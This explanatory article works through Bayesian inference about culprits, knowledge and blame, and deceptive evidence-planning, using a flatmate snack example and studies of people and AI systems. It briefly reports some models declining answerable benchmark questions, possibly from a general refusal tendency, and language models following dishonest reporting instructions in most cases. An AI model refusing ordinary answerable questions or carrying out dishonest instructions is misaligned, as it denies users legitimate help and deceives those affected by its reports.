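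The researchers also built a model that simulates walks for each suspect, along with the crumbs and sounds each walk would produce, and checks how often these match the evidence. Its accuracy across scenes correlated with the participants' at 0.87. The correlation was highest for pictures alone, at 0.96, and lowest for sound alone, at 0.79. People evidently make much the same inferences from crumbs as the model does, but their inferences match it less closely when they have to count steps by ear.

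The experiment included two AI systems from OpenAI: GPT-4, which received written descriptions of the rooms, and GPT-4V, which received the pictures. Both received the sounds as a written list rather than as audio. GPT-4 averaged about 60 with one kind of evidence and 64 with both, close to the human scores. GPT-4V stayed around 50, no better than leaving the slider in the middle. But across scenes, GPT-4's accuracy correlated with people's at only 0.37, and GPT-4V's at 0.17. GPT-4 did much better than people on the scene with the 22 steps and worse on others. Two judges can therefore have similar averages but make different mistakes, which matters if an investigator plans to use one as a check on the other.

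### Naming the culprit early

An investigator who follows events as they unfold may also have to decide when she has seen enough. In a 2024 benchmark, also set in simulated households, people and AI systems follow a step-by-step replay and try to identify as early as possible which agent caused a change. They can use visual evidence, sounds, and spoken or written language. People outperformed both GPT-4 and conventional methods that simulate many possible continuations.

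Each step changes the odds only to the extent that the suspects would have behaved differently at that point. If Ana and Ben would both start by walking down the hall, Cara can't tell them apart from the first few footsteps, however clearly she hears them. To guess well early, she has to know which later choice will separate the suspects and recognise it when it comes.

### What newer AI systems can do

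GPT-4 is now several generations old, and nobody appears to have published results for current models on either of these household tasks. The closest recent evidence comes from tasks that differ from them in important ways.

*Kierston & KierstonBench* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) simulated about 125,000 residents of Allentown, Pennsylvania, and generated phone, bank, number-plate and government records from their daily activities. Sixteen language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, then searched these records to answer questions. All 16 matched accounts to their owners, and 15 worked out who lived in a given household. But none succeeded in the five tasks that required them to identify an unknown perpetrator, such as the person behind a shooting or an abduction. Twelve models submitted at least three wrong answers each. The other four, all from OpenAI's GPT-6 family, declined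 to name anyone in any of the five tasks.

Declining was the better choice because wrong names lost points and declining did not. GPT-6 Astra's stated reason was that the records did not distinguish the perpetrators from other people nearby. Semenov and Dorofeev caution that a general tendency to refuse may partly explain why models declined. Some of the same models also declined to answer questions that most others got right. Each model attempted one version of each task once, so small differences between models mean little, but the failure on all five cases across 16 models is harder to attribute to chance.

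Results are better on written mysteries. *A benchmark for honkaku (本格) deduction* uses 70 murder puzzles from a Japanese genre that gives the reader every clue. Claude Fable 5 solved 34.3 per cent of them almost completely, including the reasoning, and earned 67.7 per cent of the available marks on average. Four other models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved between 10 and 13 per cent. The puzzles came from a private competition and were not online, so the models are unlikely to have learned the answers beforehand.

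*WHODUNIT* (Gupta, 2025) shows why that precaution matters. Gupta gave GPT-4o and two related models published detective stories. The models identified culprits reliably in the original texts but did worse after certain changes to the characters' names, especially when the new names were famous. Names shouldn't matter to someone who is weighing the clues. In any case, Cara has no puzzle writer to guarantee that the clues point to one person.

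### Where the method breaks down

The calculation depends on how accurately Cara predicts her flatmates' behavior. If Ben likes to pace while he is on the phone, his chance of leaving crumbs by the bookcase might be 0.15 instead of 0.05, and the odds that it was Ana would fall from 6:1 to 2:1. Lopez-Brau and colleagues' model would not account for pacing, because it treats walkers as efficient and fully informed about the room. They note that a richer model could include people who are exploring or don't know where things are.

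Some errors in the Allentown cases were of this kind. In a simulated school shooting, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 looked for armed adults who had left the area afterwards, but the perpetrator was a student who had died at the scene. Both models also ranked candidates by gun ownership and criminal record. Such facts may justify a higher prior, but they don't connect a person to the event, and a high prior for the wrong person can outweigh a good clue.

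Other traces are useless because every suspect was equally likely to leave them. If both flatmates must cross the same patch of floor in front of the fridge, crumbs there have a likelihood ratio of 1. When there are many suspects, even a fairly specific clue can leave too many of them. If the culprit certainly left a certain phone signal, and only 1 per cent of innocent people would have left it, about 1,250 of Allentown's 125,000 residents would still be suspects.

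Sensors other than ordinary cameras sometimes help. In *Time-Reversed Imaging*, Bacca, Conteras and colleagues (2026) tried to infer what had just happened in a room, such as whether someone had sat on a chair or wiped up a spill. Many different pasts could produce the same ordinary photograph, so they added thermal images, which show leftover body heat, and ultraviolet images, which show residues such as skin oil. They recorded 100 short scenes and found that combining the images made the task feasible, though still difficult. Cara might infer from the heat on a chair that somebody sat down to eat, but not which of her two flatmates it was. These traces also fade, and the recordings covered only the first three minutes after each event.

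The calculation can also give a confident answer when the culprit isn't on the list. Suppose the crumbs lie under a window that neither flatmate has any reason to go near, and Cara puts the probability of this at 0.001 if Ana did it and 0.0001 if Ben did. The odds are 10 to 1 that it was Ana rather than Ben, even though the crumbs would be very unlikely to be there in either case. Cara then remembers that Ben sometimes lets in a friend who smokes at that window. She gives the friend a prior of only 0.02, splits the rest equally between the flatmates, and puts the probability of crumbs under the window at 0.3 if it was the friend. The probability that the friend did it is then about 0.92. Bayes' rule only compares the suspects Cara has thought of, so she should also check whether the most likely one explains the evidence well.

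An investigator can create this problem herself by ruling people out too early. In another simulated shooting, Claude Fable 5.1 kept only phones with network activity during the minutes of gunfire, but the perpetrator's phone had disconnected one minute before. None of the later searches included the excluded phones, so better analysis of the remaining ones could not have found the right person. Assigning a lower probability to phones without activity, instead of excluding them, would have kept the perpetrator among the suspects.

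Modelling the walk more carefully can reduce all of these errors, as long as whoever left the crumbs was only trying to get back to their room and not trying to mislead Cara.

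## Inferring what an agent knew, and how knowledge changes blame

Suppose Cara has concluded from the crumbs that Ana took the snack. Ana says she thought it was hers. The crumbs can't show whether she had read the name on the box, so Cara needs other evidence.

### From behaviour to belief

People's actions depend on both their beliefs and their desires, so it is hard to infer either one alone. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, built a model that infers both at once. In their main example, a student leaves his office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, which has only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees the Lebanese truck, and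 goes back to the Korean one.

People who watched this as an animation judged that the student liked Mexican food best and Lebanese least, and that he had probably expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot, though it wasn't there. An observer who assumed he already knew where every truck was could not have explained his walk this way.

The model uses Bayes' rule. For a single action, the probability of a particular combination of beliefs, desires, percept (what the agent sees) and situation is proportional to

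P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

The last factor is the observer's prior. The other three cover what the student could see from where he stood, how it changed his thinking, and what he would then do. As in the crumb experiments, the model gives every step a small penalty and makes efficient actions more probable.

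Baker and colleagues compared this model with three simpler ones. The first assumed that the agent always knows the true situation, the second that walking takes no effort, and the third that observers infer desires and beliefs directly from movements, for instance by assuming that people want whatever they walk towards. They report that the full model closely matched participants' judgements in two experiments, and that the comparisons showed what each part contributed.

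Cara can use the same method for the label. Suppose she thinks there was a 0.3 chance that Ana would mistake the snack for her own, and a separate 0.2 chance that Ana is willing to take other people's food. If either is true, Ana takes the snack with probability 0.5. If neither is true, she leaves it. That gives two explanations for what Ana did:

- She took it by mistake: 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15
- She took it knowing it was Cara's: 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.07

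The probability of a mistake is therefore 0.15/0.22, or 0.68. The probability that Ana is willing to take other people's food has also risen, from 0.20 to 0.45. If Cara then learns that Ana read the label, the first probability falls to 0 and the second rises to 1. By peeling off the label, Ana protects her general reputation as well as her account of that evening.

Whether Ana checked the box is weaker evidence of what she already knew than it seems, so Cara also has to consider how much effort checking would have taken. People who already know something may check it again when that is easy, and people who don't know may not bother when checking is a lot of work.

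### Which beliefs people mention

Cara might also ask Ben what Ana was thinking. Ana had many beliefs at the time, and Ben will mention one or two. In *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025) studied how people choose which beliefs to mention. Their 41 participants watched a player search boxes for keys to unlock doors, then ranked three statements about the player's beliefs by how likely they would be to give each as a description.

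The researchers scored every statement on accuracy, informativity and causal relevance. Accuracy was the probability that the statement was true, given the player's moves. Informativity was how much a listener would learn from it if they could see the puzzle but had drawn no conclusions from the moves. Causal relevance was how much the moves depended on the belief the statement described. The researchers estimated this by switching the belief on or off in a model of the player. When the player walks to box 1, "she thinks there is a blue key in box 1" has high causal relevance, while "she believes box 2 is empty" has little, even if it is almost certainly true.

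Accuracy alone correlated with the participants' rankings at 0.36, informativity alone at 0.43, and the two together at 0.68. Causal relevance alone reached 0.81, and adding the other two scores raised this only to 0.82. The difference between 0.68 and 0.81 is less decisive than it looks, because the two sets of predictions were similar and the researchers tuned both to the same rankings. They also chose statements that were all plausible, so accuracy could explain less of the variation in the rankings.

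If Ben describes beliefs in the same way, he will tell Cara whatever best explains why Ana went to the fridge. He may leave out something he is more certain of, such as the fact that Ana had seen Cara unpack her shopping. Cara will learn more by asking him directly whether Ana saw this.

### Facts that only the culprit knows

What someone knows can also help identify the culprit. Suppose the box said "plain crackers", but Cara had filled it with chilli crackers and told nobody. That evening Ana grumbles about spicy food. Cara thinks a culprit would make such a remark with probability 0.4, and an innocent flatmate with probability 0.05. The likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.05, or 8. If Cara suspected both flatmates equally before, the probability that it was Ana is now 0.89.

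If Ana says nothing of the kind, the ratio is 0.6/0.95, or 0.63, and the probability falls only from 0.50 to 0.39. Cara learns little from Ana's silence because she expects most culprits to succeed in pretending not to know.

The ratio of 8 also depends on Cara keeping the secret. If she complains to both flatmates about her missing chilli crackers, an innocent flatmate may mention chilli as readily as a guilty one, and the ratio drops towards 1. Even if Cara keeps the secret, Ana's knowing about the chilli doesn't prove that she did it. She may have watched Ben eat the crackers, or he may have offered her one.

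### The concealed information test

Investigators can make it harder for people to pretend not to know something by measuring their bodily reactions. In the concealed information test, an examiner asks about a detail of the crime and offers several possible answers. *Validity of the Reaction Time Concealed Information Test in a Prison Sample* gives the colour of a stolen bag as an example. People who recognise the right answer tend to react to it more strongly than to the others, which the examiner can detect in their sweating, breathing or heart rate. With five equally plausible answers, someone who doesn't know the right one has a 1 in 5 chance of reacting most strongly to it. On three unrelated questions, the chance of doing so every time is 1 in 125.

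The test is therefore meant to detect recognition rather than lying. A more common lie detector test, the comparison question test, is meant to detect deception. Critics object that it lacks a proper control condition and too often classifies truthful suspects as liars.

*Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* recounts an early experiment by the psychologist David Lykken in which some participants committed mock crimes. Lykken detected 88 per cent of the guilty participants and misclassified none of the innocent ones. A later meta-analysis by Ben-Shakhar and Elaad, cited in *Combining Blink, Pupil, and Response Time Measures in a Concealed Knowledge Test*, found an average hit rate of 0.83 and a false-alarm rate of 0.04.

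With those rates, a positive result multiplies the odds of guilt by about 21 and a negative one by 0.18. Starting from even odds, a positive result raises the probability of guilt to 0.95 and a negative one lowers it to 0.15. The biggest improvement over waiting for a slip is that a negative result is now evidence of innocence. With 100 equally likely suspects, though, someone who tests positive has only a 0.17 probability of being guilty.

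These rates come from laboratories, and the size of the reaction varies. *Effects of Mood on Psychophysiological Detection of Concealed Information* cites a difference of 1.55 standard deviations in skin conductance between informed and uninformed participants. *The effect of age-related decline in physiological activity* compared the same people with and without knowledge to hide. It found a standardised difference of 0.63 in skin conductance, based on only 19 people, and no reliable difference in breathing. Because that sample was small and the two figures come from different kinds of comparison, the gap between them is only a rough sign of how much the reaction varies.

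Matsuda, Nittono and Allen (2012), in *The Current and Future Status of the Concealed Information Test*, report that criminal investigators seldom use the test outside Japan. Japanese police use it widely, but courts there give it little weight. One difficulty is that the examiner needs details that the culprit noticed and that no innocent suspect has heard from the news or the police.

### Degree of blame

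Once Cara has some idea of what Ana knew, she can ask how much it matters. The degree of responsibility, which measures how close an act came to deciding the outcome alone, ignores what the agent knew. Chockler and Halpern add this with their degree of blame. They list the situations that the agent considered possible before acting, work out her degree of responsibility in each, and average these using the probabilities she assigned to the situations:

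degree of blame = sum over situations of P(situation) × degree of responsibility in that situation

Their example is a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One rifle has live bullets, the rest have blanks, and nobody knows which is which. They all fire and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. But each of the ten thought there was a 1 in 10 chance that he had the live bullets, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

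Responsibility and blame can differ completely. A marksman who fires live bullets but is certain they are blanks has responsibility 1 and blame 0, and the values are reversed for one who fires blanks but is certain they are live.

In the flat, suppose Ana was 90 per cent sure that the snack was hers and knew that nobody else would take it. Her degree of responsibility for Cara's loss is 1, but her degree of blame is only 0.1. Cara may answer that Ana should have read the label. Chockler and Halpern's calculation allows for this because it works with any set of beliefs. In their example, a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that it endangers people with high blood pressure, and his patient dies. Given what he believed, his degree of blame is 0. A lawyer could argue that he should have known about the danger, because the medical literature documents it, and should have checked the patient's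 blood pressure. Given what he would then have believed, his degree of blame is high. The formula doesn't specify which beliefs to use, so Ana's degree of blame is 0.1 if we use what she believed and 1 if we use what she would have believed after reading the label.

### Blameworthiness and intention

The degree of blame also takes no account of what else the agent could have done or what it would have cost. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare the agent's act with each alternative she had:

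blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost) / N

Here δ is how much more probable the outcome was under her act than under the alternative, according to her beliefs (or 0 if it wasn't more probable). The extra cost is how much more the alternative would have cost her. The assessor picks N, which is larger than any of the costs, and a larger N gives cost less weight. The agent's overall blameworthiness is the highest value across all the alternatives.

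Suppose Ana thinks that Cara will lose her snack with probability 0.9 if Ana takes it, and 0.5 if Ana leaves it, because Ben might take it instead. Then δ is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If Ana would have to walk to the shop if she left the snack, and that walk has a cost of 2, then with N = 10 her blameworthiness is 0.4 × (10 − 2)/10 = 0.32. The cost term matters most in extreme cases. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, δ is 1, but few people would blame Bob for Tom's death.

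Under this definition, "it would have happened anyway" can be a complete defence. If Ana is certain that Ben will take the snack if she doesn't, δ is 0 and so is her blameworthiness, although her degree of blame is at least 1/2. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this even for a killing. In an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons Smith, and Black was ready to persuade Jones to kill Smith if Jones hadn't done it on his own. If Jones was certain that Black would succeed, his blameworthiness for the death is 0, although he intended it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner argue that people are rarely entitled to such certainty, and that any doubt raises blameworthiness above 0. If Jones had never heard of Black, he couldn't use this defence, because his blameworthiness depends on what he believed when he acted.

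They define intention separately from blameworthiness. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if she would have acted differently had her act not affected it. For example, suppose Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who is having lunch with Sibella. Louis wouldn't plant the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway, but he still would if Sibella were. So he intends Rufus's death but not Sibella's, though he may be highly blameworthy for both.

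This simple test fails if Louis wants both of them dead. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. Under the full definition, he therefore intends the smallest set of outcomes that, if already guaranteed, would remove his reason to act. Here that set contains both deaths, so he intends both.

The distinction matters in the flat, where Ben might take the snack because he is hungry or because Cara ate his yoghurt. If Cara were going to lose the snack anyway, Ben would still take it out of hunger but would have no reason to take it for revenge, so he intends her loss only if he wants revenge. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also cite Fiery Cushman (2008), who found that people judge how wrong an act was largely by the agent's state of mind, but decide on punishment partly by what happened.

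### Blame in groups

Judging people one at a time can leave nobody to blame for a disaster. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) gives an example in which 100 fishermen share a lake, and all the fish will die if at least 10 of them overfish. Each expects at least 10 others to overfish, so he overfishes too, and the fish die. Each correctly believes that his own choice will make almost no difference, so his blameworthiness is close to 0.

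Friedenberg and Halpern therefore start with the group. They ask how much the fishermen could have lowered the chance of disaster by coordinating, and how difficult that would have been. The group's blameworthiness is close to 0 if no two fishermen share a language, and high if they could easily have agreed on fines for overfishing. Friedenberg and Halpern then use the Shapley value to divide the group's blameworthiness among its members.

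In one worked example, a seven-member committee needs four yes votes to pass a bill. Everyone would prefer the bill to pass, but five members vote no and it fails. The blame calculation for each member uses that member's own beliefs. In the reference case, a member votes no and believes that each of the others had a 60 per cent chance of voting yes. She also believes that each person who joined in pressuring the committee would have raised every member's chance of voting yes by 5 percentage points, at a cost of 100. Changing her own vote would have cost her 2,000.

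| Change from the reference case | Group's blameworthiness | Her share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Changing her vote would cost only 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Pressure adds 3 points per person instead of 5 | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| Pressure costs 150 per person instead of 100 | 0.361 | 0.068 |
| The others had a 40 per cent chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| She votes yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

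If a member believed that pressure would not work well, the group is less blameworthy, but her own share of the blame rises slightly because her vote matters more when the group can do less. Her share is lower if she expected the others to vote yes. It is 0.073 if she thought the bill was likely to pass without her, compared with 0.125 if she thought it was in trouble. After a failed vote, every member who voted no has a reason to say she was sure the bill would pass. The calculation takes these beliefs as given, so an investigator has to test them against what members said and did before the vote.

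### How ignorance affects judgements of cause

Under all of these definitions, what agents knew matters for blame but not for who caused the outcome. People seem to consider knowledge when judging causation too. In several experiments, participants judged agents to be less of a cause of a consequence if the agents did not know about it or could not foresee it.

A well-known finding is that when two people jointly cause something, observers tend to name the one who did something unusual as the main cause. Suppose Ana boils the kettle every evening at eight, Ben hardly ever uses the oven, and one evening running both at once blows a fuse. Most people would point to Ben. Kirfel and Lagnado (2021), in *Causal judgments about atypical actions are influenced by agents' epistemic states*, argue that observers respond more to what the person who acted unusually knew than to how unusual the act was.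 Ben could have expected the kettle to be on, but Ana had no reason to expect the oven to be.

Researchers still disagree about how much this explanation accounts for. Kirfel and Phillips (2022), in *The Pervasive Impact of Ignorance*, replicated and extended 12 studies of how breaking a norm changes the way observers see an agent. Observers see people who break norms as acting more freely and more intentionally, and as more of a cause of what follows. Some researchers attribute these effects to the act itself and others to the agent's state of mind.

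This means Cara may be misled if she asks a witness "who caused it?" A witness who thinks Ana honestly misread the label may play down Ana's part in the snack's disappearance, even though Ana ate all of it.

### Choosing not to know

If ignorance reduces blame, people have a reason to stay ignorant. *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Kuang, Dana and Weber, 2007) tested this with a simple choice. In the basic version, a participant chooses either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 each. About three-quarters chose the equal split.

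In another version, participants saw only their own payoffs. A coin flip had decided whether the stranger's payoffs were the same as before or swapped. If they were swapped, taking the $6 was also best for the stranger. Participants could click a button to find out for free, but just over 40 per cent didn't. Among participants whose interests conflicted with the stranger's, fewer than 40 per cent chose the equal split.

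Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes another version in which two participants chose at the same time, and the stranger got the bad outcome only if both chose selfishly. Participants were much more likely to choose selfishly than when deciding alone. Either could have prevented the bad outcome, so each selfish choice is a but-for cause of it in a causal model, but neither participant stood out as the culprit.

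The original experiment was small, but later studies support its result. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed it in a double-blind experiment designed to rule out other explanations. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined results from 6,531 participants and found that 40 per cent avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid this information than when they received it automatically.

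Staying ignorant is also easier in a group. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* points out that people can keep a biased belief much more easily when everyone around them shares it. If nobody in the flat ever reads labels, Ana's failure to read one looks like a household habit.

### Whether chosen ignorance is an excuse

But people can be to blame for choosing not to look. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, whether a participant's ignorance excuses her depends on whether the assessor counts looking among the things she could have done. If she takes the $6 without clicking, she thinks the stranger has a 1/2 chance of getting only $1. The chance would be the same if she took the $5 without clicking, so comparing those two acts gives a δ of 0, and she seems blameless. She could also have clicked, though, and then chosen whichever option gave the stranger $5. That would have cost her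 at most $1 and reduced the chance to 0, so δ is 1/2. The button was free and right in front of her, so it is hard to see why looking shouldn't count.

She is still less blameworthy than someone who clicks, sees the conflict and takes the $6 anyway, because she only took a risk with the stranger's money. The person who clicks knows the result, so for them δ is 1.

Some assessors would go further and judge her by what she would have known if she had looked. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner apply this standard to a doctor who was too lazy to read the warnings sent to him about a drug. In the experiment, it gives a δ of 1 if the interests conflicted and 0 if they didn't, so her blameworthiness depends on a coin flip she never saw. The standard also needs a limit, because nobody can read everything. It should treat a doctor who misses one warning among thousands differently from one who doesn't open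 the envelope about his own patient's drug.

The excuse also gets weaker the more the agent already suspects. If the participant had thought a conflict was 95 per cent likely, taking the $6 without looking would have been almost the same as taking it knowingly. Similarly, the US Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) that wilful blindness requires a person to believe that a fact very probably exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

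An investigator can look for the same two signs. If Ana reads the label on every box except the ones that look like Cara's, skipping those labels is evidence that she suspected the boxes were Cara's.

### Delegation

Another way to reduce blame is to let someone else decide. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put participants in groups of four. One of them could choose a fair split, which gave everyone 5 points, or an unfair one, which gave 9 points each to herself and a second participant and 1 point each to the other two. She could instead hand the choice to the second participant, who also stood to gain from the unfair split. Afterwards, one of the two participants disadvantaged by the unfair split could pay to take points away from the others.

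The participant who made the unfair choice received most of the punishment, even when the first participant had delegated the choice to the second. Participants also delegated more often when punishment was possible, which suggests that they did so partly to avoid it.

By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, delegating shouldn't reduce blame this much. If the first participant thinks her delegate will choose unfairly with probability 0.8, then delegating makes the unfair split more likely by δ = 0.8 than choosing the fair split herself, which would have meant giving up only 4 points. Delegation substantially reduces her blameworthiness only if she honestly expected the delegate to be fair.

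In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis and colleagues, 2025), participants earned more for reporting higher die rolls. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95 per cent were honest. When they instead gave a machine a general goal, by choosing a setting between maximum accuracy and maximum profit, only 12 to 16 per cent asked for full honesty. When they had to write explicit reporting rules for the machine, about 75 per cent were honest. People were evidently more willing to cheat when they didn't have to give explicit instructions to do so.

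In further experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for human agents or for language models. Human agents carried out fully dishonest instructions in roughly 25 to 40 per cent of cases, while the models, current in 2024, did so in roughly 58 to 98 per cent. Forbidding the specific kind of cheating reduced the models' compliance with dishonest instructions but usually didn't eliminate it.

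These experiments measured cheating, so they don't show whether observers blame people less for what a machine does on their behalf. They do suggest why a vague goal is attractive. Someone who sets a machine to maximise profit can truthfully say she never told it to lie, and she needn't find out how it got its results. The investigator's best evidence is then the setting she chose and anything she knew about how the machine had behaved at that setting before.

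## Planning to mislead an investigator, and allowing for that plan

Cara calculated odds of 6 to 1 that Ana took the snack by assuming that the culprit simply walked back to their room. A culprit who expects Cara to make that calculation can choose a different route. Teo and colleagues modelled both roles and compared the model with people, first as thieves and then as investigators.

### The model, level by level

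The model draws the flat as a grid. A suspect walks to the fridge and back, one tile at a time, and drops a crumb at a random point on the return trip. Each possible path has a cost:

cost = w × path length + (1 − w) × probability of being accused

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the suspect cares about keeping the walk short. The suspect picks each path with a probability proportional to exp(−cost/τ). The suspect almost always takes the lowest-cost path when τ is small, and chooses more randomly as τ grows.

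Suppose the direct route has a length of 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a 0.8 chance of leading to an accusation. A detour has a length of 0.6 and a 0.3 chance of accusation. With w = 0.5, the weighted sum of length and chance of accusation is 0.50 for the direct route and 0.45 for the detour, so the suspect leans towards the detour. With w = 0.7, the sums are 0.38 and 0.51, so the suspect prefers the shorter route despite the higher risk of accusation.

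The naive suspect expects the investigator to accuse both flatmates equally, whatever the evidence. Since no path can change that, the suspect considers only length and takes a short route.

The naive investigator assumes that she faces such suspects and reasons as Cara did about the bookcase, by simulating walks and applying Bayes' rule. She accuses each suspect with the probability she calculates for that suspect.

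Before choosing a path, the sophisticated suspect predicts what the naive investigator would conclude from the evidence left along it, and weighs that against the path's length. The suspect may take a longer path if it is likely to leave the crumb where it would make the investigator suspect the other flatmate.

The sophisticated investigator simulates suspects who plan this way and applies Bayes' rule to the crumbs they would leave. The model includes no further levels of reasoning.

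### Framing Ana

Ben can frame Ana without taking a longer route, because one of his six short routes passes the bookcase. If his crumbs fall there, a naive Cara will put the probability that Ana did it at 0.86. If he takes that route one time in three instead of one time in six, the probability of crumbs there, given that he is the culprit, doubles from 0.05 to 0.10.

Ana's only short route passes the bookcase, but she can make the crumbs less likely to fall there by walking further elsewhere, because they fall at a random step. If she adds 15 steps around the kitchen to her usual ten, the probability drops from 3/10 to 3/25, or 0.12.

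A naive Cara, who knows nothing of this, still calculates odds of 6 to 1 that it was Ana. The correct odds are 0.12 to 0.10, or 1.2 to 1, which is a probability of 0.55. If Cara accuses Ana every time she finds crumbs by the bookcase, she will expect to be wrong in 14 per cent of cases but will actually be wrong in 45 per cent.

Ben plants evidence against a particular person, as a state does in a false-flag operation, whereas Ana only dilutes the evidence against herself. The model can't distinguish these motives when there are only two suspects, because any suspicion Ana avoids falls on Ben. If a third flatmate were home, Ana could clear herself without making Ben in particular look guilty.

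### When Cara doesn't know whom she is facing

Cara may have no idea whether the culprit planned the walk. If she thinks that a naive and a sophisticated culprit are equally likely, she averages the two probabilities for each flatmate before she divides:

- Crumbs by the bookcase if Ana did it: (0.30 + 0.12) / 2 = 0.21
- Crumbs by the bookcase if Ben did it: (0.05 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.075

The odds that it was Ana are 2.8 to 1, a probability of 0.74. Averaging the two sets of odds, 6 and 1.2, would give 3.6, which is too high.

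The crumbs are also evidence of how the culprit thinks. If the flatmates are equally likely to be guilty, a naive culprit leaves crumbs by the bookcase 17.5 per cent of the time and a sophisticated one 11 per cent. Finding them there raises the probability that the culprit was naive from 0.50 to 0.61. Teo and colleagues' sophisticated investigator doesn't consider whether the culprit was naive, because she assumes that every suspect is sophisticated.

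### People as thieves

In Teo and colleagues' first experiment, 100 participants drew routes through nine flats. Half drew routes for a flatmate fetching a snack, and the other half drew routes to help a flatmate steal one without leaving obvious evidence.

Return routes were about 2.2 tiles longer when the flatmate was stealing (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 3.0). Routes to the fridge were about the same length in both groups, which makes sense because crumbs fall only once someone has the snack. The thieves evidently thought about the crumbs they would leave and didn't just draw more elaborate routes.

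It is less clear that the participants were framing anyone. Teo and colleagues describe the routes as consistent with framing, but also report that participants tended to wander around the kitchen, which looks more like Ana's method than Ben's. The recursive model reproduced the longer return routes, but with τ fitted five times as high for thieves as for ordinary walkers. A higher τ makes movement more random, which lengthens routes even when the walker has no plan, so this randomness may explain some of the model's success.

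The researchers also gave the task to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Only 28 per cent of its answers were valid paths, and most of the others went through walls or furniture. The valid ones tended to be the shortest routes, whether or not the flatmate was stealing. These results are weak evidence of what current models would do.

### People as investigators

The second experiment had 100 new participants. They first drew a few routes as suspects, then looked at 27 scenes with crumbs on the floor and judged which flatmate had been to the fridge, using a slider that ran from 50 points for one flatmate to 50 for the other. Half of them knew that the culprit was a thief who had tried not to leave incriminating evidence, and their answers were about 10 points closer to the middle than the other half's.

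Cara's odds moved in the same direction, but participants may have reached their answers another way. The researchers compared several explanations using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that rises with poor fit and with the number of adjustable parameters, so lower is better.

| Explanation of the judgements | AIC, ordinary snack | AIC, stolen snack |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive model | 206.2 | 203.0 |
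| All paths equally likely | 200.9 | 203.2 |
| Distances only | 207.2 | 184.9 |
| GPT-4o's own answers | 232.5 | 212.5 |

The distance rule uses only how far each flatmate is from the fridge and from the crumbs. It doesn't model walks or what anyone believes others are thinking, yet it explained the verdicts on thieves much better than the recursive model did. Even for ordinary snacks, the recursive model did slightly worse than one in which suspects wander at random.

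To test whether investigators imagine the right kind of suspect, the researchers also replaced the simulated walks with routes people had drawn in the first experiment. For verdicts on thieves, the thieves' own routes gave a slightly better AIC than the ordinary walkers' routes (241.1 against 245.3), but a lower correlation with the verdicts (0.56 against 0.76). Both versions fitted poorly. Teo and colleagues suggest the drawn routes were too idiosyncratic, partly because people avoid zigzags.

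These results don't measure how often people were right. The scenes had no real culprit, because the researchers chose the crumb positions to produce a wide range of predictions.

### Recursion or a rule of thumb

People who plan a theft seem to consider what an investigator would infer. There is much weaker evidence that investigators, in turn, simulate a thief who is simulating them. Investigators may just trust the crumbs less once they hear that somebody might be deceptive. Teo and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that several layers of simulation may be too demanding or that people may prefer simpler strategies.

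Cara could use such a discount herself. It would bring 6 to 1 down towards even odds, which is roughly right if both flatmates are sophisticated. But a discount alone cannot make Ben the more likely culprit. If Ben always took the bookcase route and Ana always diluted her trail, the probabilities would be 0.30 for Ben and 0.12 for Ana, and the same crumbs would favour Ben by 2.5 to 1. Cara can reach that conclusion only by working out what each flatmate would do. A good test of recursion would use scenes like this one, where the two methods lead to different culprits.

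Researchers can separate the explanations more easily in experiments on spoken or written lies, because they can control what the listener finds plausible. Oey, Schachner and Vul (2022), in *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents*, model a liar who considers how likely each lie is to be challenged, and a listener who considers how such a liar would choose. This reasoning about each other could continue indefinitely, so the model uses Camerer and colleagues' cognitive hierarchy, in which each player responds to a mixture of opponents who reason fewer steps ahead.

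In their first experiment, 212 students played a game. The sender draws ten marbles from a box, sees how many are red, and reports a number to the receiver. In one version, red marbles are worth points to the sender and blue ones to the receiver. If the receiver accepts a report of 7 red, the sender gets 7 points and the receiver 3, whatever the true number. If the receiver challenges a lie, she gains 5 points and the sender loses 5. If she challenges a true report, she loses 5 points from what she would otherwise have received.

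With these payoffs, a report of r red marbles is worth challenging only if the probability that it is a lie is above 5/r. The receiver should challenge a 7 only if she is more than 71 per cent sure it is a lie, and a 10 only if she is more than 50 per cent sure. She should never challenge a 5. A bigger lie earns the liar more if it works, but the receiver needs less suspicion to challenge it.

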